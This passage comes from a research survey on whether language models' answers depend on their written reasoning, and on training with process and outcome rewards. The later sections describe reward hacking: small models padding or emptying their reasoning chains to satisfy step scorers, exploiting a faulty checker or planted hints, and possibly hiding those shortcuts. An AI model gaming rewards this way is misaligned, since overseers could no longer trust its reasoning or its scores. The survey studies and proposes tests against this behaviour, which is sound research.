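Using the tool to make answers depend on the models' structures also lowered average end-task accuracy, from 59% to 50% on fact-checking, from 49% to 28% on table checking and from 40% to 30% on program tracing. A likely reason is that the structures were often wrong. Without the tool, a model can ignore a wrong structure and still answer correctly, which isn't possible when the tool executes the structure.

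Some models may have taken the edit for a mistake in the prompt. To test this, the researchers warned them that someone might have altered the structure and told them to trust it over everything else. On fact-checking, the share of cases in which Qwen-3 32B followed both versions of the structure rose from 50% to 76%, which gives this explanation some support for that model. For Qwen-3 8B, the share fell from 31% to 21%. The largest model's accuracy dropped to zero under the strongest wording. Because the task has only two possible verdicts, the cause was more likely unreadable output than bad reasoning.

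Training on pairs of answers, one that followed the edit and one that ignored it, worked better on some tasks. It raised Qwen-3 8B's score on chemistry grading from 52% to 73%. On fact-checking, it raised the model's accuracy from 63% to 92% but left its consistency under editing at about 30%.

### Comparing a step with a deliberately worse one

*FACT-E* also alters reasoning, but for a different purpose. It keeps the first part of a reasoning chain and has a model write a second ending with a planted flaw, such as a wrong operation or a missing step. A model then judges which ending is better. In one problem, sin D = 0.7 and the side opposite angle D is 7. In the original ending, the hypotenuse is 10 and the answer is √51. In the flawed ending, the unknown side is mistaken for the hypotenuse, so the answer is 10.

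The first part of the score, F, is the share of comparisons that the original ending wins. A model wrote both endings in a similar style, so the comparison is meant to counter a judge's tendency to approve its own writing. For the second part, C, the model judges several times whether the chain leads to the correct answer, and the method averages the model's confidence in the positive verdicts. The total score is F × C. One chain reached the right answer but scored 0.596. It correctly said that 1 to any power is 1, but also included the irrelevant fact that any number to the power of 0 is 1.

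FACT-E calls the planted flaws an instrument, like the mail in the voting study. It measures how a flaw changes a judge's preference, but doesn't divide one effect by another as that study did. The model that produced the answer isn't asked to answer again from the altered chain, so FACT-E measures a form of relative step correctness and can't show that the answer depended on a step. The judge can also prefer a bad ending if the planted flaws it is compared with are worse.

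FACT-E's main results are also based on final answers. When GPT-4o-mini used the full version of FACT-E to choose among its own reasoning chains on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it reached 86.6% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for an ordinary chain and 82.8% for a method that combined several samples. On GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems, FACT-E scored slightly lower than the ordinary chain, at 91.8% compared with 92.4%. Choosing better answers is only indirect evidence that the method finds bad reasoning steps.

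### Editing internal variables instead of text

The steps that a model's answer depends on may not appear in its text. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) look for these steps in the model's activations and use what they find to predict whether an answer is right.

One of their tasks asks whether an item costs between two given prices. A sensible procedure has two intermediate results: whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. Earlier research had located such variables in the activations by swapping them between questions. Let r be the activations at some location, and let the rows of Q be perpendicular directions of length 1 that are supposed to carry the variable. The swap keeps everything from a base question except the part along Q, which comes from a source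 question:

new r = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source.

Suppose the base question is whether $4 is between $2 and $6, and the source question is whether $12 is between $5 and $10. If Q encodes the two comparisons, the swap should change the answer to the base question from "yes" to "no".

Huang and colleagues then apply the swap to a new question whose answer nobody has checked. They copy the variable from the new question into several questions that the model is known to answer correctly, and check whether the model now gives its answer to the new question. If it consistently does, the model probably used its normal procedure on the new question, so they predict that its answer is right. If the swap has no such effect, the model probably reached its answer some other way.

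This method produces a confidence score that depends on an intermediate result by construction. Across five tasks, it improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods on unfamiliar questions, such as those with prices in lira instead of dollars. Token probabilities were about as good on familiar questions. The method requires researchers to know what procedure the model uses and where the model carries it out. They know this for price comparisons but not for most questions people ask language models.

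### Does a confidence score use the links between steps?

Kim and Kim tested three common scores computed from token probabilities. One is the average log-probability of the tokens that the model wrote. The second is the entropy of its distribution over possible next tokens. The third is self-certainty, which Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, introduced as a measure of how far that distribution is from uniform. For a vocabulary of V tokens with probabilities p(j), self-certainty at one position is

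−(1/V) Σ log(V × p(j)).

If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, self-certainty is 0.51 and entropy is 0.33 whichever token the model selects. The log-probability of the selected token is −0.11 if the model selects the likely token and −2.30 if it selects the other.

Developers use these scores to choose among several answers to the same question. Kim and Kim had three models write ten reasoning chains for each question in five tests, then kept the chain with the best score. This design has an advantage over the calibration studies. All ten chains answer the same question, so a score can't do well just by tracking which questions are easy.

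They then disturbed the scoring, leaving the candidate answers as they were:

- They scored each step as if the earlier steps didn't exist, by blocking the model's attention to them. In a harsher version, they hid the question too.
- They computed the scores with a model of only half a billion parameters.
- They shuffled the sentences, paraphrased them one at a time, or cut off the end of the chain.

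If the scores reflect how well each step follows from the last, these disturbances should lead to worse choices. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen answers, averaged over the five tests. The last three rows average the more detailed results in the paper's appendix, which cover all three scores.

| Basis of the score | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain | 51.8% | 32.0% | 32.4% |
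| Each step with the question only | 50.0% | 29.7% | 32.1% |
| Each step alone | 49.4% | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Whole chain, small scoring model | 46.7% | 28.3% | 30.7% |
| Shuffled sentences | 50.1% | 30.1% | 34.6% |
| Appendix: whole chain | 81.8% | 46.0% | 45.0% |
| Appendix: small scoring model | 79.4% | 44.5% | 44.1% |
| Appendix: shuffled sentences | 81.5% | 43.9% | 43.8% |

Kim and Kim conclude that the scores capture fluency and familiar patterns much more than reasoning. They report an average loss below 1 percentage point in the text, but most of the losses in their table are larger, up to 5.1 points.

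The main results and the appendix also can't both be right. In the main results, Qwen3-8B gets 96% on competition problems but only 36% on GSM8K, a set of much easier school problems. In the appendix, it gets between 96% and 97% on GSM8K. On AR-LSAT, a set of law-school admission questions with five options each, it gets 23% in the main results, barely above guessing, and between 80% and 86% in the appendix. Kim and Kim don't explain the difference. A fault in how a script read the final answers would produce this pattern, so the appendix is probably closer to the truth.

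### What random selection would have scored

A small drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how much the confidence score was adding. Suppose that picking one of the ten chains at random gives 45% accuracy, picking by confidence gives 46%, and picking by confidence after shuffling gives 45.5%. Shuffling lowered accuracy by only half a point, but that was half of the one-point gain from using the confidence score.

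Kim and Kim report only one random baseline, 23.9% for Phi on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. In the main results, Phi's confidence scores chose the right answer 21.7% of the time with the reasoning chain intact, which is worse than random. Shuffling therefore had no benefit to remove, and accuracy rose to 27.8%, a difference of 12 questions. In the appendix, accuracy averaged across the three scores was 29.1% with the chain intact and 27.3% after shuffling. By those numbers, shuffling removed about a third of the benefit over random choice, which is too much to call the scores insensitive to it. Without baselines for the other 14 combinations of model and test, we can't tell which case is typical.

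High baseline accuracy causes a similar problem. Kim and Kim tested paraphrasing and cutting only with Qwen on MATH-500, where it was already right about 96% of the time. If nearly all ten chains for a question reach the right answer, almost any way of choosing among them will look good. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, or one question in 500, for two of the scores. Cutting the chains to well under half their usual length left accuracy largely unchanged, and for two of the scores it fell as more of the chain was kept.

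Hiding the steps from one another tests whether a score needs the links between them, which is narrower than testing whether it responds to correctness. A scoring model that sees the line "6 × 12 = 74" without the question or the other steps can still assign it a low probability. The score would then detect the error without using any link between steps. So even if hiding the steps doesn't change the score at all, that wouldn't prove the score measures only fluency.

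Probability-based scores can be useful for selecting answers, whether or not they respond to how the reasoning steps fit together. *PiCSAR* (2026) scores each candidate by the joint log-probability of its reasoning and final answer, and finds that both the reasoning and the answer have higher log-probabilities in correct chains. Choosing answers this way improved results by 11.7 points on AIME 2024 and 9.8 points on AIME 2025.

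### Subtracting what survives the disruption

Kim and Kim propose a contrastive score that should isolate the links between steps:

contrastive score = ordinary score − α × score with the links hidden.

If each sentence in a chain reads well but the chain as a whole is incoherent, both terms will be high and the difference between them small. The researchers set α to 0.5 and hid the question along with the earlier steps. The table compares this score with ordinary self-certainty, averaged over the three models and five tests.

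| Basis of the score | Self-certainty | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chain | 58.6% | 57.9% |
| Shuffled sentences | 57.3% | 56.9% |
| Small scoring model | 56.2% | 56.2% |

The text describes the contrastive score as more accurate and more sensitive to disruption, but these results contradict both claims. With the chain intact, ordinary self-certainty chose slightly better answers on all five tests. It was also more sensitive, losing 1.3 points from shuffling and 2.3 from the small scoring model, compared with 1.0 and 1.8 for the contrastive score. Other values of α didn't help Qwen and helped the other two models by at most 0.3 points. The idea may still be sound despite these results.

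### Confidence that comes before the reasoning

*When Confidence Rises Too Early*, from September 2026, cuts off the chain of reasoning after every step, forces an answer each time and measures the model's confidence in it. Confidence should climb step by step if the model relies on the reasoning to reach its answer, and should start high if the model had its answer from the beginning. The paper therefore uses the area under the confidence curve to detect shortcuts.

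They created three kinds of shortcut in models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In the first, the prompt for a mathematics problem included a claim that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain number. In the second, the problem's index number was the answer, and the model learned to exploit this during reinforcement learning. In the third, the checker used in training also accepted any answer divisible by 5. A response counted as a shortcut if its answer passed only while the hint or the faulty checker was in place.

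Early confidence distinguished shortcuts from ordinary reasoning, but the result depended on how the researchers measured confidence. The table gives AUROC for the mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-3B.

| Measure of confidence | Professor's hint | Hidden index | Faulty checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true answer | 0.748 | 0.947 | 0.100 |
| Agreement among 8 samples | 0.702 | 0.923 | 0.941 |
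| Confidence stated as a number | 0.763 | 0.406 | 0.475 |
| Entropy at the start of the answer | 0.784 | 0.874 | 0.904 |

The probability of the true answer works well as a measure when the shortcut leads to that answer. But a model that exploits the faulty checker will answer with some multiple of 5 instead, so the same measure ranks those cases almost exactly backwards. The entropy measure doesn't require the true answer, because it only measures whether the model has settled on an answer. It was also about ten times faster than drawing samples, but it was weaker on programming problems, with values from 0.64 to 0.77.

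GPT-4o, which read only the written chains, had an F1 between 0.60 and 0.64 on the mathematics problems, compared with 0.73 to 0.91 for the entropy measure. The chains looked like ordinary derivations, so they gave a reader little evidence to judge by.

The models usually stated lower confidence when they took a shortcut than when they didn't. The researchers read this as the model hiding its behaviour, but a simpler explanation may be that the questions were hard. By definition, the shortcut cases are questions that the model fails, or answers that a proper checker rejects, once the shortcut is gone.

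High confidence before the written reasoning begins doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. A model that can answer 6 × 12 without intermediate steps will have high confidence in 72 before it writes anything, and its written steps may still be correct. Removing the suspected hint would show whether the model relied on it, but in everyday use nobody knows in advance which hint to remove, so early confidence can only help identify which answers to investigate.

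## Training the intermediate reasoning

If the cold-store system keeps attributing compressor faults to the thermostat, its developers will want to correct the error through training. Rewarding correct final answers won't correct it, because both causes lead to "equipment failure". Process supervision would also score the named cause, but someone has to supply the labels or write a program that can replace them. Whether that work is worthwhile depends on how training on final answers alone affects a model's reasoning steps, and on whether rewarding good steps improves the model's reasoning or only its scores.

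### The first comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic. They also trained reward models, which score outputs, to choose among 96 attempts at each problem. After training on final answers, 16.6% of the chosen answers were wrong, compared with 14.8% after training on solutions written by people. The reasoning differed more. Among solutions that reached the correct answer, human raters found a wrong step in 12.4% of those from a model trained on final answers, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained on step labels.

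Much of that gap came from how training began. The model with the 12.4% error rate started from five examples in its prompt. Another model received the same kind of reward but first learned to imitate the human solutions, and raters found wrong steps in only 3.7% of its solutions that reached the right answer. These figures are rough. The 12.4% is an average over raters, and it would be 2.1% if two raters had to agree on an error and 22.8% if one was enough.

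Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared reward models built from GPT-4 and trained on either step labels or final answers. The step labels came from PRM800K, a set of solutions with human ratings of each step, which was later used to build C²-Faith. The step-trained model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so a solution with ten steps at 0.95 each would score 0.60. When this score was used to select one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, the selected solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time. Selecting with the model trained on final answers gave 72.4%, and taking the most common answer gave 69.6%.

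The two reward models were trained on different solutions, but the step-trained one also did better in smaller experiments with identical data. Lightman and colleagues didn't use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results cover choosing among solutions, not training a model to write better ones. They also scored the chosen solutions only on whether the answer was right.

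### Where step scores come from now

A process reward model scores the steps in a model's reasoning. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes two main uses: ranking or guiding a model's reasoning while it works, and supplying rewards during training. Human labels are expensive, so many later projects use automatic ones. The meaning of the score depends on where the labels came from.

A method called Math-Shepherd gets its labels from repeated continuations, the approach described earlier, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the reward for step k in the same spirit:

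r_k = P(correct final answer | question, steps 1 to k).

This is a forecast of the final answer, so the false multiplication in the vial problem would score well if a second error usually cancelled it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, a method that uses no step labels. It derives step rewards from final-answer labels and updates those rewards during training.

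Other projects look for labels that don't depend on the outcome. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases them on the Lean proof checker, and *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) generates planning problems in which exact rules determine each step's score. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) combines scarce step labels with plentiful final-answer labels. Each step can break or repair the reasoning, so the paper's model updates its estimate of whether the reasoning is still sound after each one. The final-answer label trains the last estimate. The paper reports consistent gains over earlier process reward models in ranking and reinforcement learning.

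Rewarding a model's steps during training can also work better than rewarding only its answers. In *ScalePRM* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, did better on every mathematics test when its training reward took the steps into account than when it depended on correct answers alone. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with outcome rewards only. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* reports a belief that OpenAI's o1 and o3 learned partly from process reward models, but OpenAI hasn't published how it trained them.

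*PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on step scores still focuses mostly on formal reasoning, where logic can determine whether a step is right. Logic alone can't do this for a factual step such as "the thermostat failed."

### Measuring whether the reasoning matters

A model could learn to write correct steps without using them. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of outcome rewards on how much a model's answer depends on its steps and on whether an outsider can follow them.

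Their measure of step dependence is the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). They cut the chain of thought after each token and force the model to answer. Let p_k be the probability of the model's eventual answer given the question and the first k tokens, and p_T its probability after all T tokens. Then

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T),

where the sum runs from k = 1 to T. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For two probabilities p and q, it is

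JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q),

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

Suppose a model answers two questions and ends with 95% probability on each answer. The first answer is settled before the model starts to reason, while the second depends on a calculation in the last quarter of the chain. The table uses four cut points. JS is computed with base-2 logarithms, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

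| Reasoning kept | Settled early: P(answer) | Settled early: JS | Settled late: P(answer) | Settled late: JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.90 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.714 |
| Half | 0.93 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.714 |
| Three quarters | 0.95 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.620 |
| All | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| CIR (average) | | 0.002 | | 0.512 |

CIR doesn't measure correctness, since a chain that gradually leads the model to a wrong answer scores as well as one that leads it to the right answer. The score also depends on where the decisive step comes. If a model did the crucial calculation in its first few words and spent the rest of the chain checking it, p_k would be high almost throughout and CIR would be low, even though the model had used its reasoning.

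Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether someone else could get the answer from the chain. The researchers delete explicit statements of the answer from the chain t, which leaves t′. GPT-4o-mini then reads t′ twice, once with the question q and once without it, and says what answer the reasoning leads to:

SR = 1 if answer(q, t′) = answer(t′), and 0 otherwise.

For the vial problem, "72 − 9 = 63 vials, packed 7 to a box" should pass, because a reader can finish the calculation without seeing the question. "Find how many vials are left and divide them into boxes" should fail, because it gives no numbers. SR is lenient, because a chain can pass even if it skips steps or its wrong steps clearly lead to a wrong answer. The choice of reader made little difference, since scores from GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini had a correlation of 0.97.

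### Forty tasks with outcome rewards

Yu and colleagues chose 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of generated exercises such as rotating a grid of numbers, sorting words and solving small sudokus. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 20,000 examples of each task and rewarded only its final answers. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 of the 40 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Where accuracy rose by less, SR fell on 63% of the tasks.

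Some reasoning chains ended up almost empty. On futoshiki, a number puzzle with "greater than" signs between cells, Qwen's entire reasoning was one sentence restating the task, and Llama 3.2-3B's was the phrase "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions.

The researchers suspected that the model didn't need to reason in writing on these tasks, so they repeated the training with a prompt that told it to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the models trained to reason were about 5 points less accurate, on average, than those trained to answer directly. On tasks where at least one of the two measures was high, the models trained to reason were 18 points more accurate. Low scores therefore occurred mostly on tasks that this model could learn without written reasoning. A person reading the empty chains on those tasks would learn nothing about where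 the answers came from.

Tasks with a high CIR before training tended to have a high CIR afterwards (correlation 0.40), and the correlation was stronger for SR (0.62). Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2-3B ended with low scores on many tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B, SR generally rose, though CIR still ended near zero on some tasks.

Outcome rewards worked better on the hardest level of the MATH dataset. CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. The accuracy gain was 45 points, so the 50-point mark from the puzzles isn't a sharp boundary. The rewards likely worked better here because a small model can solve these problems, and so earn the reward, only by writing useful steps.

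Wen and colleagues found that outcome rewards also improved the correctness of reasoning in a larger model, DAPO-Qwen-32B. They were responding to an earlier finding that, for large K, models without this training often matched or beat models with it on Pass@K, the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in K attempts. That finding suggested that the training had taught models nothing new, but Pass@K also counts lucky guesses. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts.

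Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. By that measure, the trained model beat the original for every K up to 1,024, and the improvement appeared early in training. An 8-billion-parameter model graded the reasoning, with manual checks, so grading errors may have affected the exact size of the gain. These results are compatible with those of Yu and colleagues, who measured whether the answer depended on the steps, mostly on puzzles that could be solved without them. Wen and colleagues measured whether the steps were correct, mostly on mathematics that requires long derivations.

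### Examples before training, or a second reward during it

Yu and colleagues tried two ways to improve the chains. For the first, they took eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero and used a stronger model, o3-mini, to write solutions as if teaching a student. They trained their model to imitate between 2 and 512 of these solutions, without the final answers, and then trained it on outcomes as usual.

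| Solutions imitated first | CIR at the end | SR at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off near 30% without the examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with larger sets of them. This agrees with the early arithmetic study, in which imitating human solutions first made such a difference. On a task that involved several changes to a grid, the model now wrote out the grid after each change instead of restating the instructions as it had before. But the examples also taught the model how to solve the tasks, so the accuracy gain doesn't prove that depending more on reasoning makes a model more accurate.

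The other remedy needs no solutions from a stronger model. It adds a second term to the reward for each attempt:

reward = outcome reward + α × SR, or reward = outcome reward + β × CIR.

To save computation, the researchers calculated CIR at ten cut points instead of at every token. They never trained on CIR and SR together, but training on one generally raised the other. Setting α or β to 1 gave the best balance. Final accuracy was about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Three more runs with β = 0.8 confirmed this for CIR, although accuracy rose more slowly at first. The researchers couldn't repeat the SR runs because of the cost. The extra term didn't reliably help on tasks where the model started with almost no correct answers, because it rewards the model for showing its work but doesn't indicate how to do that work.

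More detailed chains weren't always better reasoned. One model trained with the SR reward had to find the smallest number of swaps needed to make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It counted 10 swaps for each of two patterns, then answered −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps". A reader checking the chain can easily see that this makes no sense, but neither CIR nor SR would have penalised the mistake.

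### Teaching models to draw causal graphs

The rewards described so far don't measure the content of the steps. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models to name the variables in a causal question, draw the graph that connects them, reason over the graph and then answer. Their training set, CausalDR, is based on CLadder, the generated test described earlier. They gave DeepSeek-R1 the correct graph for each question and asked for an explanation in words, which produced 6,357 usable examples. They expanded these to 25,368 by listing the parts of each graph in different orders.

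They trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to reproduce the examples token by token. They also trained versions on the questions and answers alone. The table shows accuracy on CLadder questions about graphs and stories kept out of the training set.

| Model | Best prompting method | Trained on answers only | Trained on graphs, reasoning and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9% | 87.3% | 95.3% |
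| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.3% | 74.9% | 92.4% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 52.3% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6% | 67.6% | 92.8% |

The graphs improved too. The average score GPT-4o-mini gave them rose from 7.5 to 9.4 out of 10 for Mistral and from 8.5 to 9.6 for Llama.

Li and colleagues attribute the extra accuracy to structured causal reasoning. The comparison with answer-only training supports part of that claim, because both versions were trained on the same questions. But the full version also learned from long written explanations, and the study doesn't include a version trained on explanations without graphs, so it can't show how much the graphs add. Clarke and colleagues got four open models past 94% on CLadder with labelled questions alone, which makes the 95.3% less impressive. Gains on other material were small. On WIQA, which asks how a change would affect a described process,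 Llama's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 55.7%, a gain of 7 questions out of 212.

The training examples may also contain faulty reasoning. The researchers kept an explanation if its final answer matched the reference, and allowed several attempts. CLadder's answers are yes or no, so an explanation with a serious error has a good chance of passing. The models learned to write better graphs, but it is unclear whether they use them to reach their answers, because the researchers did not edit a finished graph to see whether the answer would change accordingly.

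### Criticising causal errors without an answer key

For many causal questions nobody has a correct graph or answer to train on. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, propose a signal that wouldn't need one. A judge reads the model's reasoning and looks for known kinds of causal error, such as ignoring a factor that affects both the supposed cause and the effect, or treating an observed association as the result of an intervention. Over many decisions, the system would also compare what it expected to happen after its own actions with what did happen. The full objective is

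loss = task loss + λ × epistemic regret + μ × consistency loss.

Epistemic regret is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and the observed results of interventions. It stays above zero when a wrong causal model happens to give the right answer, an error that an outcome reward doesn't correct. The last term penalises graphs that break the rules, for example by containing a loop.

Chang and Geng gave criticism to already trained models and let them answer again, but they haven't trained a language model on this objective. Their largest gains were on questions that each model had already got wrong. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 31% of these when asked "Are you sure?" and 91% after causal criticism. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 25% and 78%. However, the criticism drew on the benchmark's explanation and told the model that it had been wrong, so it depended on knowing the answer.

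A more careful experiment on a larger set of failures compared causal criticism with criticism of the same length and style that used no causal terms.

| Prompt after a wrong answer | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 5.2% | 52.6% |
| Criticism without causal terms | 52.8% | 74.5% |
| Causal criticism | 58.7% | 69.9% |

Most of the improvement came from getting detailed criticism of any kind. The causal terms added 6 points for GPT-4 Turbo and had no detectable effect on GPT-5.2. When the judge saw only the question and the reasoning, and didn't say that the answer was wrong, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 56% of its failures if the criticism included causal terms and 35% if it didn't. In about 300 tests, this blind criticism never caused GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-5.2 to abandon a correct answer. Telling a model that it was wrong caused it to abandon a correct answer in 10% to 31%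 of cases.

The only learning experiment is a small simulation without a language model. A hidden factor affects both X and Y, and X has no effect on Y, as with the thermostat's display and the spoiled vaccine. A learner rewarded for outcomes alone became 99% sure that X causes Y. A second learner, which also set X itself and recorded what happened, lowered that belief to 1% within about 50 rounds, and its total regret over 500 rounds was almost 40 times smaller than the first learner's. The second learner had better data as well as a different reward. The simulation is good evidence for using interventions where possible, but it doesn't show that criticism of written reasoning would work as a training signal.

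### Crediting steps by their effect on the answer

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, use a form of step dependence to decide which steps training should reinforce. To measure the credit of a step, they first cut the chain just before it, have the model answer at once and keep that answer. They then train a copy of the model to make the step less likely at that point, with a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. The credit is

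c = |ℓ(answer, original model) − ℓ(answer, altered copy)|,

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If the probability of each token fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the credit would be 0.69. Neither model sees the text of the step during this comparison. The method is meant to remove the computation that would have produced the step, which the model might otherwise carry out internally even if someone deleted the words.

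Using a separate copy for every step would be too slow during training, so the researchers measured 1,000 correct solutions for each model in advance. They marked the 40% of steps with the most credit as important and trained a small model to recognise such steps. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers, with a deduction for length. When a correct solution scored above its group, its unimportant steps were reinforced less strongly. When one scored below its group for being too long, its important steps were not penalised.

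The table gives averages over six mathematics tests. TLMRE is an earlier method that combines correctness and length in the same way but treats every step alike.

| Training | 1.5B model: accuracy | 1.5B model: tokens | 7B model: accuracy | 7B model: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 54.5% | 7,754 | 69.4% | 6,557 |
| TLMRE | 62.2% | 4,046 | 73.7% | 4,233 |
| With step credit | 62.9% | 3,319 | 73.9% | 2,491 |

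Step credit shortened the reasoning by 18% for the smaller model and 41% for the larger one, and hardly changed accuracy. On most of the tests, a separate grading model, ReasonEval-7B, rated the 7B model's steps valid more often than those from a rival method.

Like the step scores of Zhao and colleagues, credit doesn't show whether a step helps or harms. If a solution contains two errors that cancel, both may have high credit, and training would preserve them. Measuring credit also depends on the altered copy having lost only the intended step. Accuracy on 25 unrelated problems was about the same whether the copy had lost an important step or an unimportant one, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the difference in credit.

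### What prompt optimisers score

Developers can improve a system of modules without training any model by rewriting each module's instructions. DSPy, an open-source framework from 2023, and GEPA, an optimiser from 2025, automate this. By default, both score the modules together on the program's final answer, using a metric that the developer writes.

Checking only the final output can build errors into the prompts. One of DSPy's optimisers runs the program on training questions. Whenever the final output passes, it saves each module's inputs and outputs and adds them to that module's prompt as examples. If the cold-store system blamed the thermostat for a compressor fault and then answered "equipment failure", the answer would pass and the false diagnosis would become an example for the cause module.

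GEPA gives a language model a record of the run and any written comments from the metric, then prompts it to rewrite one module's instructions. A comment that the named cause was wrong is more informative than a mark for the final answer. But GEPA keeps the new instructions only if the whole program scores well with them. With either tool, a developer who has reference annotations can write a metric that compares the named cause with the true one. This is process supervision, and it requires the developer to supply the labels.

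*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead checks each part of a program against a declared contract. The contract is based on the part's expected output type, so nobody has to label individual steps and no learned model has to judge them. For the cold store, a contract could require the cause module to return one of four known causes and the confidence module to return a number between 0 and 1. It would reject a paragraph of speculation, but it would always accept "thermostat", which is one of the four causes, even when the true cause was something else.

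### Learning to satisfy the scorer

The main objection to rewarding steps is that a model may learn to score well without reasoning any better. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that process reward models learn from imperfect labels, and that a model trained on their scores can exploit the flaws. In an extreme case from *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on step scores alone. Its scores passed 0.9 out of 1 while its accuracy stayed below 4%.

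How a model games the reward depends partly on how the developer combines the step scores. Suppose a solution has four steps, of which three score 1 and one scores 0. If the reward is the average, adding six trivial but true steps raises it from 0.75 to 0.9. If the reward is the sum, as in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the same padding triples it from 3 to 9. If the reward is the product, padding doesn't help, and every extra step is another chance to fail, so the model does best by writing as few steps as possible.

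Depending on the reward, training can lead a model to write more steps or to put everything into one. In *ScalePRM*, one reward gave 40% of the weight to the average step score and 60% to a verdict on the whole solution, and the number of steps rose during training. Another reward led the model to put everything into a single step. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B learned to stop after one step when trained against one scorer, while another scorer gave high scores to empty or nonsensical responses.

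Developers can detect these cases by tracking accuracy and the number of steps during training. If the step score keeps rising while accuracy stays flat, the model is probably exploiting the scorer. That check isn't enough when the reward also includes the final answer, because accuracy may rise for other reasons while the steps stop contributing to the answer.

A scorer that wasn't used in training gives better evidence. Yu and colleagues worried that a model rewarded for SR would copy the question into its reasoning, so that a reader no longer needed to see the question separately. They therefore tested the trained models with a stricter version of SR that first removes any paraphrase of the question, and the scores still improved. Training on CIR also raised SR, which is reassuring because the reward didn't include SR. A model could still raise its CIR by writing filler before the decisive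 step. In the table of cut points, the late answer scored 0.512 because the useful calculation came in the last quarter, and the same calculation at the start would have scored close to 0. CIR tends to be higher for longer chains, with a correlation of 0.7 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but this may be because longer chains contain more real work.

Deleting the opening part of the chain and checking whether the answer stays the same would test whether that part is filler. Editing a step so that only one new answer can follow, as Somov and colleagues did with checklists and program traces, would test whether training had made the model use its steps. Planting errors in the steps would test the scorer. If the scorer approves these errors more often after the model is trained than before, the model has learned a writing style that makes the scorer too lenient. These tests all take little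 compute compared with training, but most of the studies here ran only one or two of them.

The examples of gaming come from models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and so do most of the successes with step rewards. A much stronger model might reason well enough to get high step scores without gaming the scorer, or it might find flaws in the scorer that a small model would miss. The results on small models don't show which is more likely. The most direct test of a cause module would use incidents that neither the model nor the scorer had seen, and whose true cause an engineer had confirmed on site. If the module still named the thermostat when the compressor had stopped, higher step scores after training would not reflect better diagnosis.

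## Training the confidence score

An outcome reward doesn't depend on the confidence a model states. If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, guessing earns 0.3 on average, which is better than the 0 it gets for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A correct guess earns 1 whether the model says it is 30% or 100% certain, so training doesn't encourage it to report uncertainty. Rewarding better reasoning steps doesn't change this. Developers who want useful confidence scores have to include the stated confidence in the reward.

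### A reward that favours the true chance

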